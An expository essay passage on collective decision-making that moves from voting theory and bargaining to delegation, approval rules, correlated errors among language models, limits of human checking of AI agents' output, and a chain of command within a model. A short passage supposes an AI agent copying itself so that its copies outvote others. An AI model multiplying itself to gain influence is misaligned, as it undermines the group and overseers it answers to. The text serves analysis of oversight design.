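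### Majorities that go round in circles

When members want different things, a group can vote. The mill with the best flour won the bakery's simple count, but suppose the staff rank all three mills as follows.

| Staff | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Best flour | Cheap | Punctual |
| 4 | Cheap | Punctual | Best flour |
| 3 | Punctual | Best flour | Cheap |

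The mill with the best flour beats the cheap mill by eight votes to four, the cheap mill beats the punctual mill by nine to three, and the punctual mill beats the one with the best flour by seven to five. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the group's preferences are circular, like those of McCulloch's imaginary animal. If the bakery votes on two mills at a time and drops the loser, whoever sets the order of the votes can make any mill win without having more votes than anyone else.

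Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group wants a rule that turns any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. It also wants the rule to meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how members rank those two.
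- No member's preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule can do all of this. Not every vote goes wrong, because many sets of rankings produce no circle. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings, which don't show how much anyone cares.

### Adding preferences or multiplying gains

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 uses that extra information. It describes each member's preferences with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Members choose the prospect with the highest expected utility, the average over its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the group chooses in the same way, and is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs (apart from a constant):

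W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The theorem does not specify the weights. This is a serious gap because the units of utility are arbitrary. A member who doubles all his utilities has the same preferences as before but twice the influence.

John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 avoids this problem. It starts from what members get if they fail to agree, and selects the outcome with the largest product of their gains over that default. For two members with defaults d₁ and d₂, the product is:

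(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

If one member doubles his numbers, every product doubles and the choice stays the same.

Suppose two partners are choosing a bakery's opening hours. If they cannot agree, it stays closed and both get 0.

| Choice | First partner | Second partner | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mornings | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Evenings | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Middle of the day | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

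With equal weights, the sum ties between mornings and evenings. The Nash product selects the middle of the day.

However, the partners could toss a coin and let the winner decide. Each would have an equal chance of getting 9 or 1, which averages 5, more than the 4 each would get from the middle of the day. Nash's full theory allows such lotteries, and the toss has the larger product, 25. The difficulty is that the loser, left with 1, would rather reopen the discussion and get 4.

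If opening in the middle of the day were instead worth 6 to each partner, it would have the highest sum (12) and the highest product (36), and the coin toss would be worse for both partners. So whether a group should choose a leader at random depends on how good its best compromise is.

### Minds as committees

Some writers on AI alignment have used these rules to describe a single mind. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth imagines someone who will not trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Wentworth calls such preferences incomplete rather than indifferent, because an indifferent person would swap if paid a penny. No ordinary utility function can represent incomplete preferences.

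In a committee of two choosing a pizza, either member can veto a swap. One wants pepperoni and does not care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and does not care about pepperoni. If the committee has a pizza with one of these toppings, it will not swap it for a pizza with only the other, but it will accept one with both. Wentworth argues that committees of this kind can represent any preferences that do not form a cycle, provided there are finitely many options. He suggests that human behaviour, which often depends on how a person reached the current situation, may resemble the choices of such a committee more than those of a single utility maximiser.

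A reader objected that subagents in a brain probably compete for attention by something closer to majority vote. This fits the research on the basal ganglia better than a requirement of unanimity does, since a strong escape signal can override hunger. Another reader replied that the model only needs unanimity among the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision. This preserves the model but makes it harder to test, unless someone can specify in advance which subagents are strong enough.

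Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell in 2023, argues that members with vetoes can do better by giving some of them up. The two use themselves as an example and assign these utilities:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David receive random offers to replace their current pizza. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose they make a contract under which each sometimes waives his veto, with probabilities chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. If this moves them from mushroom to anchovy in an extra 10% of cases, and from anchovy to pepperoni in another 10%, the net effect is that pepperoni replaces mushroom 10% of the time. Each gains an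 average of 0.1 in utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such a group has a reason to keep making contracts until it acts like a single utility maximiser.

They admit several weak points. Unless the members expect the same offers, they may not find probabilities that suit them both. In the example, the members also plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the loss comes from the short-sighted way the members use their vetoes. An agent with incomplete preferences can remember what it has turned down, so that it never settles for something it likes less. The contract is also of little use if members can break it, and nobody knows what would enforce one between parts of a brain.

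### Coalitions and leaders

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, proposed in 2025 that intelligent agents are best understood as coalitions of subagents that cooperate and compete, a view he calls coalitional agency. He objects that Harsanyi's weighted sum cannot protect each member's interests separately. If Alice and Bob each value every extra cake equally, a weighted sum gives all the cakes to whoever has the greater weight. With equal weights, every division of the cakes gives the same total, so a tiny bribe could decide who gets them.

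A commenter replied that Alice and Bob might reasonably agree to give everything to whoever's cakes turn out to be cheaper to provide, since both can expect to gain from the deal before they know who that will be. Ngo agreed, but answered that the deal encourages both to lie about the costs and the loser to break it.

Ngo therefore thinks that subagents should bargain over procedures that reward honesty, since they cannot foresee every decision they will face. Examples include having one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece, giving each subagent its own type of decision, and voting. For a whole mind, Ngo suggests a prediction market for beliefs, auctions for the right to carry out plans, and votes on values. He favours a voting rule that picks an option at random, with each option's probability equal to its share of the vote. Arrow's theorem does not cover rules that use chance.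 Ngo describes the proposal as vague and tentative, and he has not shown that subagents would converge on this design.

Cole Wyeth, who studies the mathematics of intelligent agents, objected that some capable agents, such as simple chess programs, have no obvious subagents. Where subagents exist, he expects a successful coalition to become so unified that an observer can ignore the subagents. His example is the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialised organisms that looks and behaves like a single jellyfish. He also argued that a coalition is unstable because its members could choose a leader at random.

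Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is very far from the best outcome the members could all reach. Whether that is true depends on the options, as the example of the two partners shows. If the middle of the day is worth 4 to each partner, the coin toss is their best fair arrangement and Wyeth's objection succeeds, but if it is worth 6, Ngo's reply succeeds.

A leader who keeps the job makes many decisions, which strengthens Ngo's argument. Suppose the partners also have to choose a recipe and a shop sign. Getting her way is worth 9 to the first partner on the recipe and 1 on the sign, and the second partner's values are 1 and 9. If a coin toss picks a leader to decide both, the leader gets 10 and the other partner gets nothing, so each expects 5. If each partner instead makes the decision they care about more, each gets 9. The more decisions a group faces, the more chances it has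 to make such exchanges, as long as its members care about different things.

Ngo accepted that coalitions can collapse, just as countries can fall into dictatorship, but argued that other countries tend to overtake the dictatorships. Another commenter thought non-dictatorships might lose this advantage once AI can do most human work. Neither offered data, and competition between countries is at best weak evidence about what happens inside a mind. Wyeth later said he had become less confident in the standard theory of rational agents, though Ngo's alternative still had not convinced him.

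Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, thinks the difficulty is the lack of a theory that describes a whole agent and its parts with the same kind of mathematical object. In such a theory, a company and its employees, for example, could both have beliefs and goals, including goals about each other. Game theory usually treats all players as being on one level, and the economic theory of institutions describes the members as agents but the institution as a set of rules. Kulveit compares the situation to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and card players had noticed similar patterns but had no common mathematics for them. He wants the theory to express what it means for a whole to treat its parts kindly, and to help with AI systems whose training has given them conflicting aims.

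The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy responded with a toy model in which a set of agents has a joint aim only if some combination of beliefs and goals would make their combined choice the single best one. Two players who each toss a coin can each have an aim while the pair has none. The model gives a precise criterion for whether a group counts as an agent, but it is so simple that we can learn little from it about companies or brains.

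### What a new member changes

When a group adds a voter, its existing members lose some influence. With equal weights, the thirteenth member of a bakery reduces everybody else's share of the vote from 8.3% to 7.7%. The effect on one member can be much larger. Suppose a third partner joins the two who were choosing opening hours and had chosen the middle of the day, which was worth 4 to each. The newcomer gets 5 from mornings, 1 from evenings and 2 from the middle of the day. The Nash products are now 45, 9 and 32, so the bakery opens in the mornings and the second partner's gain falls from 4 to 1.

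The second partner therefore has a reason to refuse the newcomer, however well he bakes. The partners could protect her by counting her gain twice in the product, which makes the products 45, 81 and 128 and restores the middle of the day. But the other two would have to agree, and they might have to renegotiate the weights with every new partner. A company avoids this problem with most recruits by hiring them without giving them a vote.

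Copying creates a further problem when members are computer programs. Suppose one of the three supporters of the punctual mill is an AI agent. If it makes three copies of itself and each copy can vote, the punctual mill gets six votes and beats the mill with the best flour. Computer security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many.

Other rules have the same weakness to different degrees:

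- Under a weighted sum, two copies with full weight count twice.
- Under Nash's rule, copying the first of the two partners changes the products to 81, 9 and 64, so the bakery opens in the mornings.
- Under a rule that requires 90% acceptance, one objector among twelve cannot block a decision, but an objector and its copy among thirteen can.
- Under a quorum of 15, an agent with 14 copies can reach the quorum alone. The copies are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is also much weaker evidence that the choice is good.

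Unanimity is the exception, because the original could already block any decision and a copy with the same preferences adds nothing. It is therefore the hardest rule to exploit by copying, although it also scales worst to large groups.

One remedy is to give all the copies of an agent a single shared vote. This works while the copies remain alike, but copies that do different work may learn different things and come to disagree, and the group would then have to decide when a copy had become a new member. Another remedy is to tie votes to something that programs cannot duplicate, as companies do with shares. Shareholders would not gain shares by copying themselves, but a newcomer with excellent judgement and no money would have no vote. Both remedies need a reliable register of who holds which votes, because anyone who can alter the register can change the result.

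## Coordination: when to decide at the centre and when on the spot

People with the same goal can still get in each other's way. Two bakers trying to save their company money may order the same flour on the same morning because neither knows about the other's order. A central office could prevent this if it knew enough about both bakers, but economists have long disagreed about how much a central office can know.

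### Knowledge that does not travel well

Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a society's main economic problem is to use knowledge that nobody has as a whole. Much of it concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. Hayek thought nobody could gather this local knowledge in one office, though he conceded that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. Statistics leave out local knowledge because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location and quality. A head office that knows only that it has forty sacks of flour in stock cannot tell whether they are at the branch that needs them.

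Hayek also thought that economic problems arise only because things change. If a plan could stay right for years, a central office might be able to write it. But daily adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver, depend on people who can see what is happening and act at once.

But people on the spot know little about what is happening elsewhere. Hayek's answer was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people all over the world use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

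Prices do this only for things that people buy and sell. If two branches of a bakery share a van, no market price shows either branch how much its choice of delivery time costs the other. The company needs another way to convey that information.

### Two branches and one van

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory for such cases in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*. They define a team as a group whose members share a goal but not all their information. The theorist specifies what each member observes and who passes information to whom, then looks for the decision rules that give the best expected result. Comparing the best results with and without a phone call or a report to head office shows how much that communication is worth.

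Suppose the van normally delivers bread to both branches at six in the morning. Each day, each branch would be better off with its bread either an hour earlier or an hour later. The two possibilities are equally likely, and one branch's needs reveal nothing about the other's. Call the time that suits branch *i* tᵢ and the time it chooses dᵢ, both in hours after six. Deliveries at different times also cost the company extra driving, so the total loss is:

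loss = (d₁ − t₁)² + (d₂ − t₂)² + k(d₁ − d₂)²

The number *k* shows how much a mismatch between the branches matters compared with a poor fit to local needs. With *k* at 1, four arrangements give these losses:

| Arrangement | Days when both need the same time | Days when they need opposite times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A centre that knows nothing delivers to both at six | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each branch follows only its own needs | 0 | 4 | 2 |
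| Each branch moves half an hour towards its own needs | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A centre that knows both branches' needs decides | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

A centre without local information coordinates the branches perfectly but serves both badly, while independent branches meet their own needs but coordinate badly. The half-hour rule produces half the loss of either arrangement, even though nobody gives orders in the morning and the branches never communicate. Each branch knows that the other will move by only half an hour, so they can never be more than an hour apart.

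More generally, the best rule of this kind is for each branch to move by 1/(1 + *k*) of the time its local needs call for. A common rule like this can coordinate people without a commander. Somebody has to work it out and get both branches to follow it, but that takes one meeting rather than a daily exchange.

The fully informed centre does better still because it can tell the two kinds of day apart. It moves both deliveries by an hour when the branches agree, and by only 20 minutes, in opposite directions, when they don't. But this advantage comes from its information rather than its authority. If the two managers phoned each other each morning, they could calculate the same times themselves and lose the same 0.67.

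### How good the reports must be

A real centre has to rely on reports. Suppose each branch sends a report that is sometimes wrong about whether the branch needs an early or a late delivery. A sensible centre allows for this by moving the deliveries less. The last column below shows how often each report must be right for the centre to match the best silent rule.

| k | Loss if each follows only its own needs | Loss under the best rule | Loss with a fully informed centre | Accuracy the centre needs |
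|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 93% |
| 10 | 20.00 | 1.82 | 0.95 | 71% |

To be of any use, the centre needs almost perfect reports when mismatches hardly matter, but rather poor ones are good enough when mismatches matter a great deal. The calculation leaves out the delay and distortion introduced as reports pass through several layers of managers, which would raise the accuracy required at the start.

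Delegation also works only when the people on the spot know something the centre does not, because passing the same information among more agents does not create new information. *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (2026) cites Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi as proving that, without signals from outside, networks of AI agents that delegate decisions do worse than centralised ones.

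Now suppose ten branches depend on each other, so that every pair with different delivery times adds to the loss, with *k* still at 1. The total loss is 90 if branches follow only their own needs, 10 if deliveries are fixed at six, 9 under the best rule, and about 8.2 with a fully informed centre. Under the best rule, each branch now moves its delivery by only six minutes, so local knowledge has become almost useless. Every branch also had to change its rule when the others joined. If the ten branches instead shared five vans, one for each separate pair, each pair could keep the half-hour rule and the total loss would be 5. A new pair could then join without affecting the others.

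### Branches that exaggerate

Team theory assumes that everyone wants what is best for the company. But branch managers often care more about their own branch, which gives them a reason to mislead whoever makes the decision.

The business historian Alfred Chandler thought that a company without a managerial hierarchy was little more than a federation of independent offices and could not coordinate properly. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, gave its divisions great freedom and relied on committees to connect them. In 1923 he set up a General Technical Committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas. It left the division managers' authority intact, and Sloan later said it mostly just passed information between divisions.

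Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, tried to explain how both men could be right. Their model has the same losses as the van example, with each branch bearing half the loss from a mismatch. Local needs can fall anywhere within a range, so managers have room to exaggerate them. The managers either report to a head office, which makes both decisions and wants the best total result, or talk to each other and decide separately. Nobody can prove what they say, and the company cannot commit in advance to a decision rule or to payments for honest reports.

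Suppose *k* is 1 and a manager who cares only about her own branch needs her bread 15 minutes late. She expects head office to move the delivery by less than she wants, because it also cares about the other branch, so she would like it to believe she needs the bread 20 minutes late. If *k* is 10, head office compromises more, and she would like it to believe about 28 minutes.

A higher *k* has the opposite effect when she talks to the other manager, because it gives her less reason to exaggerate. When *k* is 1, he cares mostly about his own customers and moves very little to suit her, so she would like him to believe she needs the bread an hour late. When *k* is 10, he wants to stay close to her delivery time, and 33 minutes would be enough. A greater need to coordinate therefore makes reports to head office less informative and conversations between branches more informative.

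Listeners expect exaggeration, so they don't take exact figures at face value. In the model, managers can credibly convey only a range, such as "slightly late" or "very late", and the ranges get wider as needs become more extreme. Head office always learns more than the branches learn from each other, but the difference shrinks towards zero as *k* grows.

The paper's formulas give the following average losses. The mildly biased managers put 60% of the weight on their own branch's results and 40% on the other's.

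| k | Selfish managers, head office decides | Selfish managers, branches decide | Mildly biased managers, head office decides | Mildly biased managers, branches decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.176 | 0.169 |
| 1 | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.703 | 0.696 |
| 10 | 1.090 | 1.138 | 1.003 | 1.002 |

Head office should decide only when managers are fairly selfish and coordination matters a good deal. Alonso and colleagues proved that if managers are somewhat biased towards their own results but give them less than 17/28 of the weight (about 61%), the branches should decide, however important coordination is.

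Some of the differences in the table are tiny. With mildly biased managers and *k* at 10, local decisions reduce the loss by less than 0.1%. Letting the managers talk matters far more. When *k* is 10, selfish managers lose 1.94 if they decide without speaking and 1.14 if they talk first. This fits Sloan's view that a committee without power could be worth having.

The model assumes that head office has no interests of its own, which favours the centre. It also leaves out the time spent communicating, whoever decides, and gives both divisions equal importance. The main result still holds if the divisions differ somewhat in size, but not if the difference is very large.

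### Trust and delegation in real firms

A chief executive who delegates has to trust local managers not to abuse the freedom. *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) added this concern to Garicano's model, in which people solve common problems themselves and pass rare ones up the hierarchy.

Suppose a chief executive has time for ten problems a week, and each plant has one problem a week. If plant managers settle 80% of these problems themselves, she can run 50 plants, and if they settle 90%, she can run 100. Each plant earns 1 a week if someone handles its problem properly and nothing otherwise, and its manager costs 0.7. If she handles all her problems properly and the managers handle 95% of theirs properly, expanding from 50 plants to 100 raises weekly profit from 13 to 25.5. If the managers handle only 70% properly, profit is 3 either way, so the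 cost of training them to settle more problems would make the expansion lose money. How far a company can trust its managers' decisions therefore affects both how much it delegates and how large it can profitably become.

Bloom and colleagues collected data on almost 4,000 medium-sized manufacturers in 12 countries (NBER, *International Differences in Decentralization and Productivity*, 2009). They measured how much say plant managers had over investment, hiring, production and sales. Managers had the most say in the United States and northern Europe, and the least in southern Europe and Asia. Firms with headquarters in regions where people trust each other more were significantly more likely to delegate, even when the researchers compared regions within the same country. Larger firms also delegated more.

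Trusting regions may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also compared multinationals' plants within the same country, which share its laws and labour market but have owners from different countries. In California, for example, a plant with a Swedish parent company would typically have more freedom than one with a French parent, because trust is higher in Sweden. Parent companies also delegated more when people in their country had more trust in people from the plant's country.

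Trust between two countries might result from good business relations. The researchers therefore used only the part of trust predicted by religious similarity between the countries, and the link to delegation remained. This supports a causal effect of trust only if religious similarity affects delegation through trust alone. In a 2009 working paper, Bloom and colleagues found that non-hierarchical religions were associated with more decentralised firms, so religion may also shape what managers consider normal. The evidence for a link between trust and delegation is strong, but it is less certain that trust explains the whole link.

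Delegating more does not necessarily improve a firm's results. A recession could favour either arrangement, because local managers may see sooner which customers are disappearing, while a head office may find it easier to close a plant or dismiss staff. Philippe Aghion and colleagues examined this in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (2021), using data on firms in ten wealthy countries and American census data. They compared firms by how much they had delegated before the 2008 financial crisis. In the industries the crisis hit hardest, firms that had delegated more did better than centralised ones.

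Delegation was measured before the crisis, so firms cannot have delegated because they were coping well with it. But firms that delegate may also have better managers or more flexible products, which could explain the result. The result fits Hayek's argument that local knowledge matters most when conditions change, though it concerns only how much plant managers may decide within companies that all kept a head office.

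### Room to adapt at the bottom

In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) makes a more general case for local freedom. He defines intelligence as adapting efficiently, with little data and energy, and argues that biological systems do this better than current AI because their cells and organs adapt too, whereas an AI system usually learns only in its software while its hardware stays fixed. His theorem concerns how much a lower layer's commitments limit the layer above.

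In this theory, a layer has a finite list of possible commitments, and its policy is the set of commitments it has made. The policy's completions are all the ways of adding further compatible commitments, including adding none. Suppose a branch can commit to selling cakes and to making deliveries. If head office requires neither, the branch's policy has four completions: cakes, deliveries, both, or no further commitment. If head office requires cakes, two completions remain, and if it requires both, only one remains.

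The layer above can use only what these completions provide. Each supplies at most one term for its vocabulary, and a statement either includes a term or leaves it out, so *N* terms allow at most 2 to the power of *N* statements. The theorem follows from this count:

U + C ≤ 2^N

C is the number of correct outputs for the upper layer's task. U, which Bennett calls utility, is the number of additional completions that the task's least restrictive correct policy allows. In the example, the ceiling falls from 16 to 4 and then to 2 as head office adds requirements.

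Bennett concludes that a higher layer can become more adaptable only if the lower layer commits to less, but the inequality implies this only when the higher layer has already reached its ceiling. A lower layer with 20 completions gives a ceiling of more than a million, and most organisations would never notice if that ceiling were halved. The ceiling is also inflated, because many statements describe the same situation. The 16 statements about the branch, for example, describe only four situations.

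Real organisations break some of the theorem's assumptions. If no branch can make deliveries, head office can pay a courier, which adds an option that did not come from the layer below. The theorem also counts options without accounting for the resources they use. Bennett acknowledges that the theory does not explicitly model how resources accumulate, and that more options may take more computation to search. Freedom at the lower levels makes adaptation possible, but people still need a rule or some information to use it well together. In the van example with *k* at 10, branches that use their freedom to follow only their own needs lose 20, compared with 2 if both always take their bread at six.

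Bennett's account of excessive control is easier to apply. Suppose two branches must share a delivery time, and one can take bread at five, six or seven, while the other can take it at seven or eight. They can agree on seven. If head office then requires the first branch to finish unloading before seven, no time suits both. Each can still run its own shop, but they can no longer act together. Bennett compares this, only as an analogy, to cancer, in which cells stop functioning as part of the body and grow independently.

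He also describes Nordbat 2, a peacekeeping force in Bosnia in the early 1990s whose commanders set the aims and let units choose how to achieve them. He reports that it was substantially more effective than Dutch forces in the same region, which followed stricter rules. He presents the case as an illustration, not as evidence for the theorem. One of the tests he proposes is a simulation in which researchers vary how many decisions a group makes locally, change its environment abruptly, and measure how quickly it adapts and whether it holds together.

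## Control: who can approve, correct and stop

A branch manager who is free to act on local knowledge may also act on mistaken judgements. Companies often guard against this by having someone else approve her plans, but that person can also make mistakes, such as rejecting a good plan. A company's errors depend on how well its people judge and how it combines their judgements.

### Two approvals or one

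In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two extreme ways of combining fallible judgements. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower office and then a higher office approve it. In a polyarchy, each office can approve projects alone, so another may still approve a project that one rejects.

Suppose two managers at a bakery judge proposals for new cakes. Each accepts a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, independently of the other. If both must approve, 64% of good proposals (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of bad ones (0.2 × 0.2) go ahead. If one approval is enough, a proposal fails only when both managers reject it, so 96% of good proposals and 36% of bad ones go ahead.

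Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees to the comparison. A committee of three that decides by majority accepts 89.6% of good proposals and 10.4% of bad ones. The table shows the results of applying each rule to 50 good and 50 bad proposals. Each accepted good proposal earns 1 and each accepted bad one loses 1, but some columns multiply either the gain or the loss by ten.

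| Who must approve | Good cakes launched | Bad cakes launched | Net gain | Net gain if bad cakes lose 10 | Net gain if good cakes earn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 40 | 10 | 30 | −60 | 390 |
| Both of two | 32 | 2 | 30 | 12 | 318 |
| Either of two | 48 | 18 | 30 | −132 | 462 |
| Majority of three | 44.8 | 5.2 | 39.6 | −7.2 | 443 |

When both kinds of error are equally harmful, a second manager doesn't help under either rule, because the bakery only trades one kind for the other. Requiring both managers to approve is best when a bad cake could make customers ill, while letting either approve is best when each failure loses little money and one success could cover many of them. A bakery can use both rules, for example by letting any baker try a new icing but requiring two people to approve an ingredient that contains nuts.

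The committee makes fewer errors of both kinds than one manager, but it takes more work. If the second manager reads a proposal only when the first manager's decision doesn't settle the outcome, each of the two-manager rules averages 1.5 readings per proposal. The committee averages 2.3, even if its third member reads only the proposals on which the other two disagree.

Adding managers worsens the main weakness of each two-manager rule. With five managers, only 33% of good proposals survive if all must approve, and 67% of bad ones go ahead if any manager can approve alone.

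Larger committees do better. With eleven members, a majority vote accepts about 99% of good proposals and 1% of bad ones. Edward Moore and Claude Shannon proved a general theorem that a system can be completely reliable even if its components are not. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, argued that the theorem has little relevance to organisations because it requires infinitely many components, at infinite cost. Cost is less of an obstacle for AI, since running a model a hundred more times is far cheaper than hiring a hundred managers. But the committee calculation also assumes that members make their mistakes independently.

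### Judges that make the same mistake

Language models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

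Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. But using models from different companies did not reliably prevent shared errors. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

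Random choice is a weak baseline because models are more likely to give some wrong answers than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter comparison that accounts for how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. This helps to distinguish a similarity specific to two models from an error that most models make. The distinction matters to researchers who want to know why models agree, but a bakery that relies on two models to check a recipe is no safer if the error they share is a common one.

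In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fifteen independent models that were each right only 70% of the time would have reached about 95% by majority vote. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, which the paper treats as a sign that the group knows the answers. This is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the correct answer 98.7% of the time.

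Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their predictions reduces the typical error by 8% when the correlation is 0.77, and by 32% when it is 0.2. Some of the correlation probably comes from events that nobody could have foreseen, and newer models may behave differently.

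The choice of structure matters less when decision-makers share the same errors. Suppose the bakery's managers share one judgement in half of all cases, with the same accuracy as before, and judge independently in the rest.

| Who must approve | Good and bad proposals accepted, independent judges | Good and bad proposals accepted, half of judgements shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 64% and 4% | 72% and 12% |
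| Either of two | 96% and 36% | 88% and 28% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% and 10.4% | 84.8% and 15.2% |

Each rule's results move halfway towards the 80% and 20% that one manager achieves alone. If all the judgements were shared, the three rules would give the same results.

Shared judgements also weaken the second chance that a polyarchy should provide. Kim's team simulated a labour market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

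Models are also poor at checking similar models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. A second judge is therefore likely to help more if it has different evidence. For example, one manager could read the recipe while another tastes the cake, and one AI agent could read a program while another runs it.

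### Authority on paper

A second approval also does little if the second person does not examine the proposal. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows too little to judge a proposal will often accept it if the subordinate's interests are close enough to her own, which gives the subordinate real authority.

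If the bakery's second manager signs half the proposals unread, 72% of good ones and 12% of bad ones go ahead. The figures are the same for two managers who share half their judgements. The organisation chart shows two approvals, but they protect the bakery much less than two careful readers would.

The superior could check more, but Aghion and Tirole pointed out that this may discourage subordinates from looking for good ideas, since she will overrule them more often. Suppose an owner learns enough to choose for herself in 30% of decisions, and her manager has a good proposal in 80% of the rest. The manager then effectively decides 56% of the total, and nothing happens in the remaining 14%. If the owner doubles her share to 60% and the manager responds by finding good proposals in only half of the rest, the manager decides 20% and nothing happens in 20%.

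If the owner's own choices are worth 1 to her and the manager's are worth 0.8, doubling her checking raises her average gain only from 0.75 to 0.76. An owner with too many subordinates to supervise may therefore get more initiative from them, though she gives up real authority.

This problem is likely to be worse with AI agents, because they can produce work much faster than a person can check it. A supervisor who needs 20 minutes to check a change to a program can check 24 in an eight-hour day. If an agent submits 100 changes and five are bad, a random sample of 24 has about a 75% chance of including at least one bad change. The supervisor will probably learn that the agent makes mistakes, but about four of the five bad changes will go through unless she holds back the whole batch. Sampling therefore helps her decide whether to trust the agent, but it does not replace approving each change.

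### One stop switch or many

The rules for approving an action also determine who can stop it. If a cake needs approval from both of two managers, either can stop it by refusing, but if one approval is enough, a manager who objects needs the other to refuse as well. In a chain of command, the person at the top can in principle stop everything with one order.

But everything also depends on that person. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralised system. A highly capable person at the top does a lot of good by choosing capable managers, but a poor one can fill the company with poor managers. An outsider who wants to take over a centralised system also needs to bribe, threaten or deceive only one person.

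Suppose each bakery owner has a 10% chance of being disastrously bad in a given year. If one owner runs ten bakeries, there is a 10% chance that all ten suffer. If ten unconnected owners run one each, it is almost impossible for all ten to suffer, but there is a 65% chance that at least one does. Ten owners are therefore safer if each can ruin only her own bakery, but much more dangerous if any one of them could poison the town's water. An important disagreement about AI is whether the damage from one bad system would stay local or spread. People who expect it to stay local have more reason to want many independent systems.

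A group of equals can keep working after losing several members, but no member can order the others to stop. The group can agree in advance that any member may stop the work, which makes missed dangers less likely but false alarms more common. If each of ten members independently stops the work by mistake on 2% of days, the group loses about 18% of its days, and a group of 50 would lose about 64%.

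A group can also give someone the power to stop its members without the power to direct them. American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, as happened four times in March 2020. The exchanges cannot tell traders what to buy, but they can stop them all because the traders all depend on the exchanges. The method works only while members share something they depend on.

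Responsibility is also harder to establish among equals. If a cake makes someone ill after one member chose the recipe, another ordered the nuts and a third wrote the label, each can say that the harm depended on the others. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government officials, who mostly work in hierarchies, so a chain of command does not automatically solve the problem. But it does identify a superior who has to answer for the result, even if she had only formal authority and did not know which ingredients were used.

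### A chain of command inside one model

AI companies have to decide whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions in a "chain of command". The October 2025 version has six levels.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Spec that no message can override | Never help to build biological weapons |
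| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages to the model | Adjust behaviour to a user's age |
| Developer | A customer who builds a product on the model | Give maths students hints, not solutions |
| User | The person using the product | Solve this problem for me |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can override | Avoid swearing |
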